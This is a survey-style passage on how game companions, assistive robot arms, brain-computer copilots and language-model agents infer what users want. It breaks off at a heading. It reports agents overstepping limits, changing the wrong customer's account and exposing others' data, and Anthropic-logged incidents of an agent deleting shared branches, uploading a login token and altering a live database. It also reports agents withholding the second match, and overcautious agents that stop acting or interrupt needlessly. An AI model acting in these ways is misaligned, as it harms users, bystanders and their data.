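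Ally checks the state of the game before it speaks or acts. It can look up its own health and ammunition, its teammate's condition, nearby items and the state of the fight, and it was trained to look again instead of relying on what it saw earlier. These checks reduce guessing about the game, but they can't reveal what the player is thinking.

Ally also remembers players from one match to the next. After one tester asked it to look out for a Beryl rifle, it started finding one in later matches without a reminder. A remembered preference becomes part of the common ground, so the player can say less next time. But Ally could over-interpret the request if the player wanted the rifle for only one match.

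Krafton rented internet cafes and had more than 1,000 players try versions of Ally in about 40,000 matches. According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, the company first rated each version with its own formula, a weighted sum of measures of dialogue and action. The players ranked the versions quite differently, so Krafton adjusted the weights to match what the players valued.

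The head of Krafton's game AI research told reporters that players dislike bots that are too good (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표*). The company would rather build a partner that people enjoy playing with than one that beats everyone. These accounts come from the developers, who have an interest in Ally's success, and they don't include a figure for how often it misunderstood an order. TechRadar (2026) covered the launch of the public test under a headline that described the writer as "not impressed so far", but that is one journalist's early impression.

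Ubisoft built a prototype game, Teammates, around spoken orders. The player directs two robots through an enemy base by voice. Ubisoft (2025) describes the game as an experimental research project, and a few hundred people were already trying it in a closed test, according to Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates*. Such a test could show whether people enjoy giving orders when the game depends on them, but the results may not apply to games where orders are optional.

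More detailed evidence about players' preferences comes from a research game. Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, had 24 people solve a virtual reality puzzle by pushing coloured stones onto matching circles. Everyone played alone and with three versions of an AI companion. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 20, and a higher experience score is better:

| Companion | Workload | Experience score | Players who liked it best |
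|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Waits for spoken commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Proposes a plan and waits for agreement | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Solves the puzzle alone | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

Players had the least to do with the companion that did everything, but none of them liked it best. They were split almost evenly between preferring a companion they gave orders to and one they discussed a plan with. Discussion let players correct the companion before it acted, but its replies took three to five seconds, and one player complained, "I could have finished the game if there was no discussion."

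The puzzle had no opponents, so a pause did far less harm than it would in a firefight. The companion that solved it alone also took no instructions, unlike the Peacekeeper Elite agent, which accepts them but sometimes refuses. Players might accept an occasional refusal from a teammate that usually does what they ask, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a teammate.

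## Assistive machines that guess a goal from a joystick or a brain signal

People who can't use their hands may steer a robotic arm with a joystick or with brain signals that a cap picks up from the scalp. Either way, the arm receives far less information than it needs. A typical joystick moves in two directions, while the robot's hand can move and turn in six ways, so the person has to keep switching the joystick between modes. People who own such arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort, according to *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017).

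In shared control, also called shared autonomy, the person supplies part of the movement and the machine supplies the rest. Unlike a ping, a joystick gives the machine new evidence many times a second, and the person can start correcting a wrong guess at once. But the person and the machine move the same arm, so when the machine guesses wrong, it also pulls against the person.

### Helping before the goal is certain

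Many earlier systems helped only after they had predicted a single goal with high confidence. If several objects stand close together, that may not happen until the hand has almost arrived. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed a method that can help from the start:

1. The machine keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. A push on the joystick counts in favour of the goals that it would reach efficiently.
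2. For each movement the arm could make, the machine works out how much effort would remain for each goal, and averages these figures using the probabilities.
3. It makes the movement with the lowest average, adds it to the person's own, and starts again.

The quantity in the second step is

expected remaining cost = Σ P(goal) × (remaining cost if that is the goal)

Suppose two cups stand 60 cm apart, and the remaining cost is simply the distance to the right cup or the left one. The machine gives the left cup a probability of 0.7 and the right cup 0.3. The hand starts midway between them but 40 cm short, so each cup is 50 cm away. The table compares some movements of 10 cm from there, and from a later position directly between the cups:

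| Hand's position | Movement | Distance to left cup | Distance to right cup | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm short | None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 cm short | Straight ahead | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 40 cm short | Straight at the left cup | 40.0 | 48.2 | 42.4 |
| 40 cm short | Ahead, leaning slightly left | 40.8 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| Between the cups | None | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Between the cups | Left | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
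| Between the cups | Right | 40.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 |

From the first position, the machine moves ahead and leans slightly left. This brings the hand closer to both cups, so it helps even if the person wants the right one. Between the cups, no movement helps with both. The machine moves left, and a person who wants the right cup has to steer against it.

If the hand stays on the centre line, the machine's movement starts to increase its distance from the right cup about 19 cm before the hand is level with the cups (30 × √(0.7 − 0.3)). With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, this happens about 28 cm before, so a more confident machine starts pushing the hand away from the right cup sooner.

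The person can reverse the push by steering right. If that input is three times as likely from someone who wants the right cup as from someone who wants the left, the weights become 0.7 for the left cup and 0.9 for the right, and the right cup's probability rises to 56%. But someone with a weak or shaky signal may not produce such clear evidence in time.

Javdani and colleagues count only the person's inputs as evidence of the goal. If the arm's own movement counted too, the machine would grow more confident in its guess just by acting on it. The machine also never asks a question or moves the arm just to learn more, because their method assumes that the next input will reveal the goal. They expect people to find constant questions frustrating, and the person's joystick inputs usually provide new evidence anyway.

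### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues compared the expected-cost method with blending, which combines the person's movement with a planned movement towards the most likely goal and gives the plan more weight as confidence in that goal grows. Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less with the expected-cost method, but felt more in control with blending.

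They also tended to like blending more. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to use each method averaged 4.9 for blending and 4.1 for the expected-cost method, although the difference was not statistically significant. One person said they were a little faster with the expected-cost method but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". People who preferred blending had often steered against the machine's help, perhaps because the machine approached the object differently than they did.

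Javdani and colleagues got a different result in 2017 with a harder task, positioning a fork above one of three bites of food. They analysed data from 22 people who tried four kinds of control: blending, the expected-cost method, the joystick alone, and an arm that chose a bite and did everything itself. Blending helped during only 31% of the task, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence it needed to start helping. By then, people had already done the slow work of turning the fork to point down. The expected-cost method helped with that from the beginning, because the turn is the same for every bite.

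People speared their chosen bite faster and more often with the expected-cost method than with blending or the joystick alone. They felt less in control than with either alternative, but this time they ranked the method above blending. People may accept a loss of control more readily when the machine takes over something difficult, though the two studies also used different robots and different kinds of participants.

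The fully autonomous arm was the fastest, but it ignored what people wanted to eat. "It did not account for the marshmallow I wanted," one person complained. On average, people ranked it below even the plain joystick, although that difference could be due to chance.

The expected-cost method could also fail after identifying the right bite. If the arm had the wrong position for the bite, it kept moving the fork back to that spot while the person tried to correct it. A better guess about intent would not fix this error in locating the food. The machine would need to detect that the person keeps resisting and reduce its help.

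All the participants in the feeding study were able-bodied. People who need such an arm every day might value the saved effort more, or might care more about keeping control. Javdani and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dae-Jin Kim and others in which people with spinal cord injuries often preferred more control, though more automation didn't make them faster.

### What newer systems change

Some newer methods check for signs that the list of goals is wrong. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a system by Zurek and colleagues that tests whether any goal on its list can explain the person's behaviour, and returns control to the person if none can. In the cup example, this would help someone who wants a spoon lying between the cups, a goal that the two-goal calculation could never identify.

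In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 participants preferred a new method to two other assistants and to steering the robot arm themselves. The twelfth preferred to steer alone. Participants complained that one of the other assistants often resisted their inputs and that the second "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The new method reduced the time participants spent steering, and they found using it about as intuitive as steering without help.

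An assistive arm can reduce how much a person steers without finishing the task sooner. *Assistron* (2026) tested an arm that takes spoken and joystick commands and infers where the person wants to put several objects. People took 324.5 seconds with this assistance and 305.9 seconds with a joystick alone. But with assistance they gave commands for only 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds, which is 40% less than steering for the whole task with the joystick alone.

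People who were slowest with the joystick gained the most from Assistron (*r* = 0.762). Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because someone who has an unlucky, slow run with the joystick will probably do better on the next run with any method, and the comparison counts that improvement as a gain from Assistron.

People may also keep steering because they don't know that the machine has guessed their goal correctly. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the arm move in a way that makes its guess obvious, for example by heading clearly towards the tissue it predicts the person wants. The person could then let go of the joystick, or correct a wrong guess earlier. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) argues that movement alone may not reveal the guess, and compares visual and sound displays in a study of 25 people. In the cup example, an arm that moves ahead to help with both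 cups can't use that movement to show which one it favours.

### A copilot for brain signals

A brain signal recorded from outside the skull is much noisier than one from a joystick. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) combined such a signal with an AI copilot in a September 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The study had four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity. A decoder turned the recordings into movements, and the copilot used these to infer what the person was trying to do.

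In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives these results:

| Task | Participants | Result with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Without impairments | Reached targets at 2.1 times the rate without it |
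| Cursor | Paralysed | Reached targets at 3.9 times the rate without it |
| Robotic arm | Paralysed | 93% success, but could not complete the task without it |

With the copilot, the paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one person. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer who was not involved in the study, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that it had no control group and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The participant was paralysed from the waist down, so he could presumably use his arms and may not be typical of the people who would need a robotic one.

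The copilot can produce such gains without reading the brain signal any better. According to one of the researchers in Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, it combines the decoder's output with information about the surroundings (such as video of the arm), the task's dynamics and the history of control. Choosing among eight equally likely targets takes only 3 bits, far fewer than steering a cursor precisely to an arbitrary point.

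Suppose, using invented figures, that there are eight targets and a decoded movement points to the correct one 30% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. If three movements in a row point to the same target, and their errors are independent, the probability that this target is correct is 0.3³ / (0.3³ + 7 × 0.1³), or about 79%. The copilot can then move the cursor smoothly and hold it still, which the person may find hardest. A poor signal can therefore be enough to identify the goal when the copilot knows the possible targets.

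The brain signal still has to contribute something, because a copilot that knew all eight target positions but received no signal would choose the requested one only an eighth of the time. The published results don't show how much of the gain comes from better guesses about the target and how much from better movement once the copilot has guessed. Researchers could separate the two by replaying the same brain recordings with the targets hidden from the copilot, with many more possible targets, and with a copilot that identifies the target but leaves the movement to the person.

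A copilot that relies on likely targets may also do badly when someone wants something unusual, such as putting a block on the bare edge of the table. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists unknown targets and changing surroundings among the problems for future research.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers try to avoid guessing the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains an assistant to increase human empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach. Someone who can reach eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Opening a door to eight more places raises this to 4 bits, but opening a second door to the same places adds nothing.

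Du and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks. They compared it with assistants that guessed the person's goal. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the centre:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
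| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Considers every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Keeps the person's options open | 100% | 4.80 |

Guessing the goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Otherwise, the assistant that guessed sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made further progress. The assistant that kept its options open avoided this but was slower. The step counts leave out failures, which makes the assistants that often failed look better than they were.

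Twenty real people then played Lunar Lander, in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. They made 50 attempts with each of two copilots, neither of which could see the flags. They landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also earned a reward for keeping options open. The second copilot mostly slowed and steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. The ordinary copilot had no explicit list of goals, so this part of the study doesn't show that keeping options open works better than guessing the goal well.

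The reward for keeping options open had to be small, because when Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering kept many landing sites within reach, which landing would have ruled out, so the copilot maximised its reward by preventing the landing the player wanted. An arm that waited midway between two cups would fail in the same way.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by measuring the effect of the actions a person tends to take, rather than of every action they could take. The assistant receives a larger reward when the person's current action has a greater effect on later situations. In one Overcooked kitchen, it averaged 91.3 points, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the person's reward and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. An assistant that acted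 at random scored 69.3, higher than both of those alternatives.

The partner in these tests was a program trained to imitate people. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all situations, whereas most people care about a few outcomes and would give up many others to get one of them.

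Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them. People often close off options on purpose, as when they sign a lease or commit a whole team to the dragon. An assistant can't tell a welcome loss of options from an unwelcome one without some idea of what the person wants.

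*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control while increasing its user's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore combines the interests of several people. It covers goals they might have without trying to identify their current ones, and it accounts for their limited rationality, which the usual measure of empowerment leaves out.

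*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that write code. The assistant adds the longest piece of text whose overall probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold were 50% and each word had a 90% chance of coming next, it would write six words and stop, since 0.9⁶ is about 53% and 0.9⁷ is about 48%. At a design decision with several plausible answers, it would stop at once and leave the choice to the programmer. The method still relies on guessing what the programmer would write, so someone who wants an unusual version of routine code will have to delete the usual one.

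## Tests of language-model agents on underspecified instructions

If an agent cancels the wrong flight, the user may not get the seat back, whereas a programmer can delete code that an assistant guessed wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a standard for what an agent should know before it takes an action that may be hard to undo, and tests whether agents meet it.

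The main example is the instruction "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which assumes that exactly one reservation fits the name. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition, and listeners usually accept it unless somebody objects. For an agent, a search result showing two reservations can serve as the objection.

### The look-or-ask standard

Under this standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the request meets at least one of three conditions:

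- Seen to hold: the agent's lookups show that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- Settled by the user: the agent has raised the question, and the user has said which reservation to cancel or has explicitly approved the action.
- Disclosed in time: the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

This rule is stricter than weighing the value of information, which lets an agent skip a question when a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm. Here it doesn't matter how rare a second Sophia Silva is, so the rule is easy to apply. But if a search tool returns only the first match, the agent has to ask every time, even when almost every name is unique.

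Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any agent can do. Let α₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking anything when one reservation matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. Then

|α₁ − α₂| ≤ *d*

where *d* is the most that the probability of any set of transcripts (the agent's lookups and their results up to its first question or action) can differ between the two cases. If the lookups return the same results in both, *d* is 0 and the two probabilities are equal.

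The proof compares the two cases one move at a time. Both start with the same instruction, so any given first move is equally likely in both. The lookup then returns the same results, so the same holds for each later move until the agent asks or acts. An agent that acts 95% of the time when there is one match will therefore act 95% of the time when there are two, however capable it is. Adding a warning to the prompt can't fix this, because it will lower both figures by the same amount.

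### One reservation or two

To see what agents do in practice, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 instructions of this kind. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action, and its prompt described only its role. They ran 36 earlier models 80 times in nearly every set-up, and the three newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) in some of them. The table shows how often the agents took the action:

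| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, which illustrates the proof, nothing pointed to a second record, and even the newest models went ahead almost every time. This row therefore tests the search tool more than the agent. The count is a fairer test because it shows that the instruction fits two reservations, and the agent can open the second one with another search. With the count, the newest models always opened the second reservation and then never acted on the instruction.

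Most of the earlier models could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning just before acting on the record in front of them. They acted 8% of the time when they opened the second record and 74% of the time when they did not. More cautious models may be more likely to open it, but a comparison within one model suggests that opening it also makes acting less likely. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, it opened the second record in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and its rate of acting fell from 95% to 3%. When there was only one match, it still acted in 96% of runs.

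The researchers then added a line to the prompt telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorize, and to ask if a description fits more than one record. This cut the 54% in the table to 9%, but it also stopped many agents from acting when they should have. Seven of the 36 earlier models became selective, still acting at least 80% of the time when only one record matched. Another 16 acted at most 25% of the time in that case.

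Adding a false claim to a request could make models either less or more likely to act on it. In a second set of tasks, a user might say, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty," when the folder's record shows one item. Among 27 earlier models that usually acted when such a claim was true, adding the false claim lowered the rate of acting from 67% to 28%. But when users added "There is only one" to a request that fitted two records, the rate rose from 65% to 78% among 18 models that acted reliably when only one record fitted. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier models check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

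Models that acted too soon often did not tell the user about the other match. The researchers gave 13 earlier models an action that could be undone, and 12 of them took it when the search had counted a second matching record. Eleven of those 12 mentioned the second match to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### Changing the wrong customer's account

τ-bench is a set of customer service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. One of its lookup tools returns the first customer whose name and zip code match. No two customers in the original tasks share both, so Zhao and colleagues added a second customer who did to 87 retail tasks.

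When the tool returned a different customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, made the same wrong-referent error in about 20% of conversations.

The researchers also tried other lookup tools, with a simulated customer who knew their own street address:

| What the lookup did | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
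|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returned both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returned both, with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Asked for the street and returned only a match | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer matched, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did no measurable harm. The check's zeros follow from its design when the customer gives the right street, and the researchers didn't test customers who lied about their street or had forgotten it. Hiding part of the street solved one problem but led the agent to read out the other customer's street name while asking which address was right. This happened in almost two thirds of the conversations where it could.

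Asking helps only if the answer distinguishes between the possibilities, as the Pan Am crew at Tenerife found when they asked about the third exit. The two newest models made 14 changes to accounts they had already asked about. Ten of these changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that identified the right customer.

The one-in-four figure applies only when two customers match and the wrong one comes first. If each came first equally often, the figure would be about one in eight. The problem is also probably rarer in practice than in this benchmark. In a survey of 418 lookup tools, about 40% of the general-purpose tools that limited their results did not indicate that more records existed. But nearly all of them returned at least ten records, enough to list both customers.

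### Long tasks with a piece missing

Some instructions leave out far more than which record to use. According to Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, Pan and colleagues studied this in 2025 by summarizing the instructions in existing coding benchmarks and measuring how well models responded to feedback over several turns. A summary may leave out details that a model can do without, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on the shortened tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. Their method has three steps:

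1. A language model divides an instruction into pieces and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context. "List top customers", for instance, is missing a constraint if nobody has explained whether "top" refers to revenue or to number of orders.
2. The model scores each piece for how badly the task needs it (its criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (its guessability). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability), so an essential piece that an agent could easily guess has a low priority. The system then deletes one or two pieces.
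3. Agents try the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the missing information is critical. If they succeed only sometimes, it makes the outcome unpredictable. If they always succeed, they can infer it.

The researchers also remove cases where the deletion leaves a different but complete task. "Find me all users" is a clear request, even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

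The final set has 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. The 100 from MCP-Atlas require agents to choose and use tools. The table shows the share of these tasks that four of the five models solved in at least one of three attempts. It omits the fifth, Gemini 3 Pro, because Pu and colleagues give two conflicting figures for it. The last column shows each model's total gain divided by the number of questions it asked.

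| Model | Full instruction | Piece missing | Piece missing, could ask | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

Much of the drop in the third column comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. They chose tasks that strong models could solve with the full instruction, and filled half of the sample with ones that agents had always failed when part of the instruction was missing. The recovery when models could ask questions is more informative. Every model improved, but none got back to its original score, even though the simulated user had the missing information and was willing to give it.

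GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts and gained the least per question. A language model reviewed the questions and judged some unnecessary in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked any. It criticized the quality of the questions in nearly all of them, most often because GPT-5.2 had packed several questions into one. Gemini 3 Flash asked questions in only half of its attempts, and the reviewer found that it had asked too little in 31% of those.

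In software repair, being able to ask questions did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and solved 79% of the shortened tasks whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 solved 69% when it could not ask and 91% when it could, asking in 81% of attempts. The best policy for asking therefore depends on how much the model can work out by itself, as well as on the instruction.

Agents also responded to what they were told about the user's time. When the prompt described a very busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions on the MCP-Atlas tasks and gained 16.7 points of partial credit. When it described a supervisor waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, or 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 each for the 124 asked of the executive. Whether the extra questions were worth asking depends on the value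 of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues did not measure.

Replacing a detail with vague words could do more harm than deleting it. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption when given words such as "the file", but sometimes asked for the detail when it was missing entirely.

### Answers the agent could have looked up

Users sometimes leave out a detail because the agent can easily find it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without opening the cart buys those as well, although it could have found them without asking the user.

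Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini in each of two simulated environments, AppWorld, where agents use everyday apps, and ALFWorld, a text-based household:

| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had seen the information but acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Something else | 9 | 2 |

The first row covers gap-filling in the strict sense. For instance, an agent asked to delete a payment card everywhere deleted it from one app and assumed that no other app had stored it. The second row covers a different problem, which another search or a question to the user might not solve. This problem was by far the more common one in ALFWorld. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents guess without looking and happen to be right.

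Jiang and colleagues built ACCORD, a system that pauses the agent before every action that would change something. A second model receives the proposed action, the instruction and the record so far. It points out relevant facts that the agent has already seen and looks up missing ones, but can't change anything itself. If the action conflicts with the evidence, the second model blocks it, shows the agent the evidence, and lets the agent try again.

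On the harder AppWorld tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. But most of GPT-5-mini's improvement came from two instructions added to the prompt, one to explore first and one to inspect real content instead of guessing. With these instructions and no second model, it reached 60.4%. On the easier tasks, the second model contributed more, raising the rate from 72.0% to 78.0%.

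When GPT-5-mini reviewed its own proposed actions without more evidence, its success rate on the harder tasks fell slightly, to 40.1%, often because it rejected good actions based on wrong assumptions about the apps.

### Teaching agents when to ask

When neither the instruction nor the environment has the answer, the agent has to recognize that it needs to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to get agents to do this by prompting alone. Agents usually report a single level of confidence, which may be low because the task is hard or because the request is unclear. Matsnev's prompt separates these causes by having the agent give its confidence in the next action and also rate, from 0 to 1, how much the user has left open. If that rating reaches a threshold, the agent has to ask.

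About half of the household tasks in one test were missing the object or its destination. Matsnev's figures for precision, recall and accuracy imply these approximate rates of asking:

| Model and threshold | Asked when something was missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 0.25 | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, 0.5 | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1, 0.75 | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, 0.25 | 98% | 73% |
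| DeepSeek-v3.2, 0.5 | 93% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, 0.75 | 98% | 24% |

With a threshold of 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2 does well but GPT-5.1 asks almost no questions, so a developer would have to set the threshold separately for each model. It may also need to change with the task. In a shopping test with a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 11% of the requests with missing details. The extra self-assessment may have distracted the agents. Across all five models and benchmarks, they completed 27.0% of tasks with this method and 28.6% with a simpler confidence prompt.

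Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models tended either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. Their tests covered question answering, where a mistake produces a wrong answer but not an unwanted action, such as cancelling a flight.

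Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for agents that act. They trained a separate small model to put questions to the user when a tool's result suggested that something was missing. Its reward was

average log-probability of the user's true goal after the answer − the same average before the question

The model earned no reward for a question if the answer didn't improve its prediction of the goal. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn a reward by asking vague ones.

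On τ-bench tasks with vague instructions, the agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without this helper. An untrained helper stepped in 4.2 times per task and did not improve the result (14.9%), whereas the trained one stepped in 1.3 times and raised success to 17.8%. The trained helper made much better use of the user's attention, but the gain in success was small. The airline half of the test had only 50 tasks, so its three-point improvement amounts to one or two more tasks per run.

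In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a trained model that matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The model learned to favor questions relevant to the task that users could answer. Asking more questions often did not improve the results further and sometimes made them worse.

The alternative is to check each action just before the agent takes it. The system that She and colleagues built checks in turn whether the tool fits the task, whether the details given to it come from the context, and whether the context allows only one reading. The checking model doesn't see the proposed action during the last check, so it can't look for reasons to approve it. Averaged over 11 models, 2.1% of unwanted actions got through, compared with 44.3% when a model gave a single verdict. Unnecessary interruptions were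 also more common, at 14.5% compared with 10.9%, but that estimate comes from only 34 cases in which the action was acceptable.

Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when most actions are fine. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 actions are unwanted and that these rates hold:

| Method | Unwanted actions stopped | Unwanted actions missed | Unnecessary interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 28 | 22 | 104 |
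| Three checks | 49 | 1 | 138 |

The three checks stop 21 more unwanted actions but cause 34 more interruptions. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the actions are bank transfers, but perhaps not if they are calendar entries. On a second benchmark with fewer underspecified requests, the three checks missed fewer unwanted actions (18.7% instead of 32.4%) and interrupted fewer successful attempts (13.0% instead of 31.2%).

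These methods ran on different tasks with different models, so their scores don't show which is best. Some newer tests count both too much caution and too little as errors. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in which the agent should act with versions in which it should not, so an agent can't do well by always holding back. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), another test, HiL-Bench, penalizes agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they need help.

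### When the user is also a language model

In most of these tests that let the agent ask questions, a language model answers them. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but the model may be much easier to work with than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, varied less, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An agent that seldom asks questions would look better with them than with a person who sends a one-line instruction.

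Test results can also depend on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points across user models. Compared with tests on people in four countries, tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

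In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated users who would make an agent fail even though the task was still possible. GPT-5.4 scored lower with these users in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. In telecom support, its score fell from 81.5% to 56.2%. The results show that an agent can score well with a cooperative user and still have serious weaknesses. They don't measure how the agent would do with an average customer, because the researchers selected the users for being difficult.

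Simulated users can make mistakes that no real customer would. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, the original simulated customer did not know their own email address. When the agent asked for it, the customer made one up, often using an address the agent had just listed. Checks on simulators can miss faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that gave one agent more favorable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four sets of checks detected it.

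The Sophia Silva tasks need no simulated user, because each run ends once the agent replies to the instruction. They can show whether an agent asks a question, but not whether the question would get a useful answer or whether frequent questions would annoy the user. The agent also has no history with the user. A human assistant who had booked Sophia Silva's flights for a year might know which reservation was hers without searching or asking, and these tests can't show whether an agent would learn to do the same.

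## Reports from deployed agents and developers' rules for reading instructions

The customers and flights in these tests are imaginary, but agents in daily use work on real code and shared servers, where a misread request can harm people who never gave the agent an instruction. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, keeps an internal log of such incidents and describes several in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model taking initiative in a way the user did not intend.

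### Short requests, large actions

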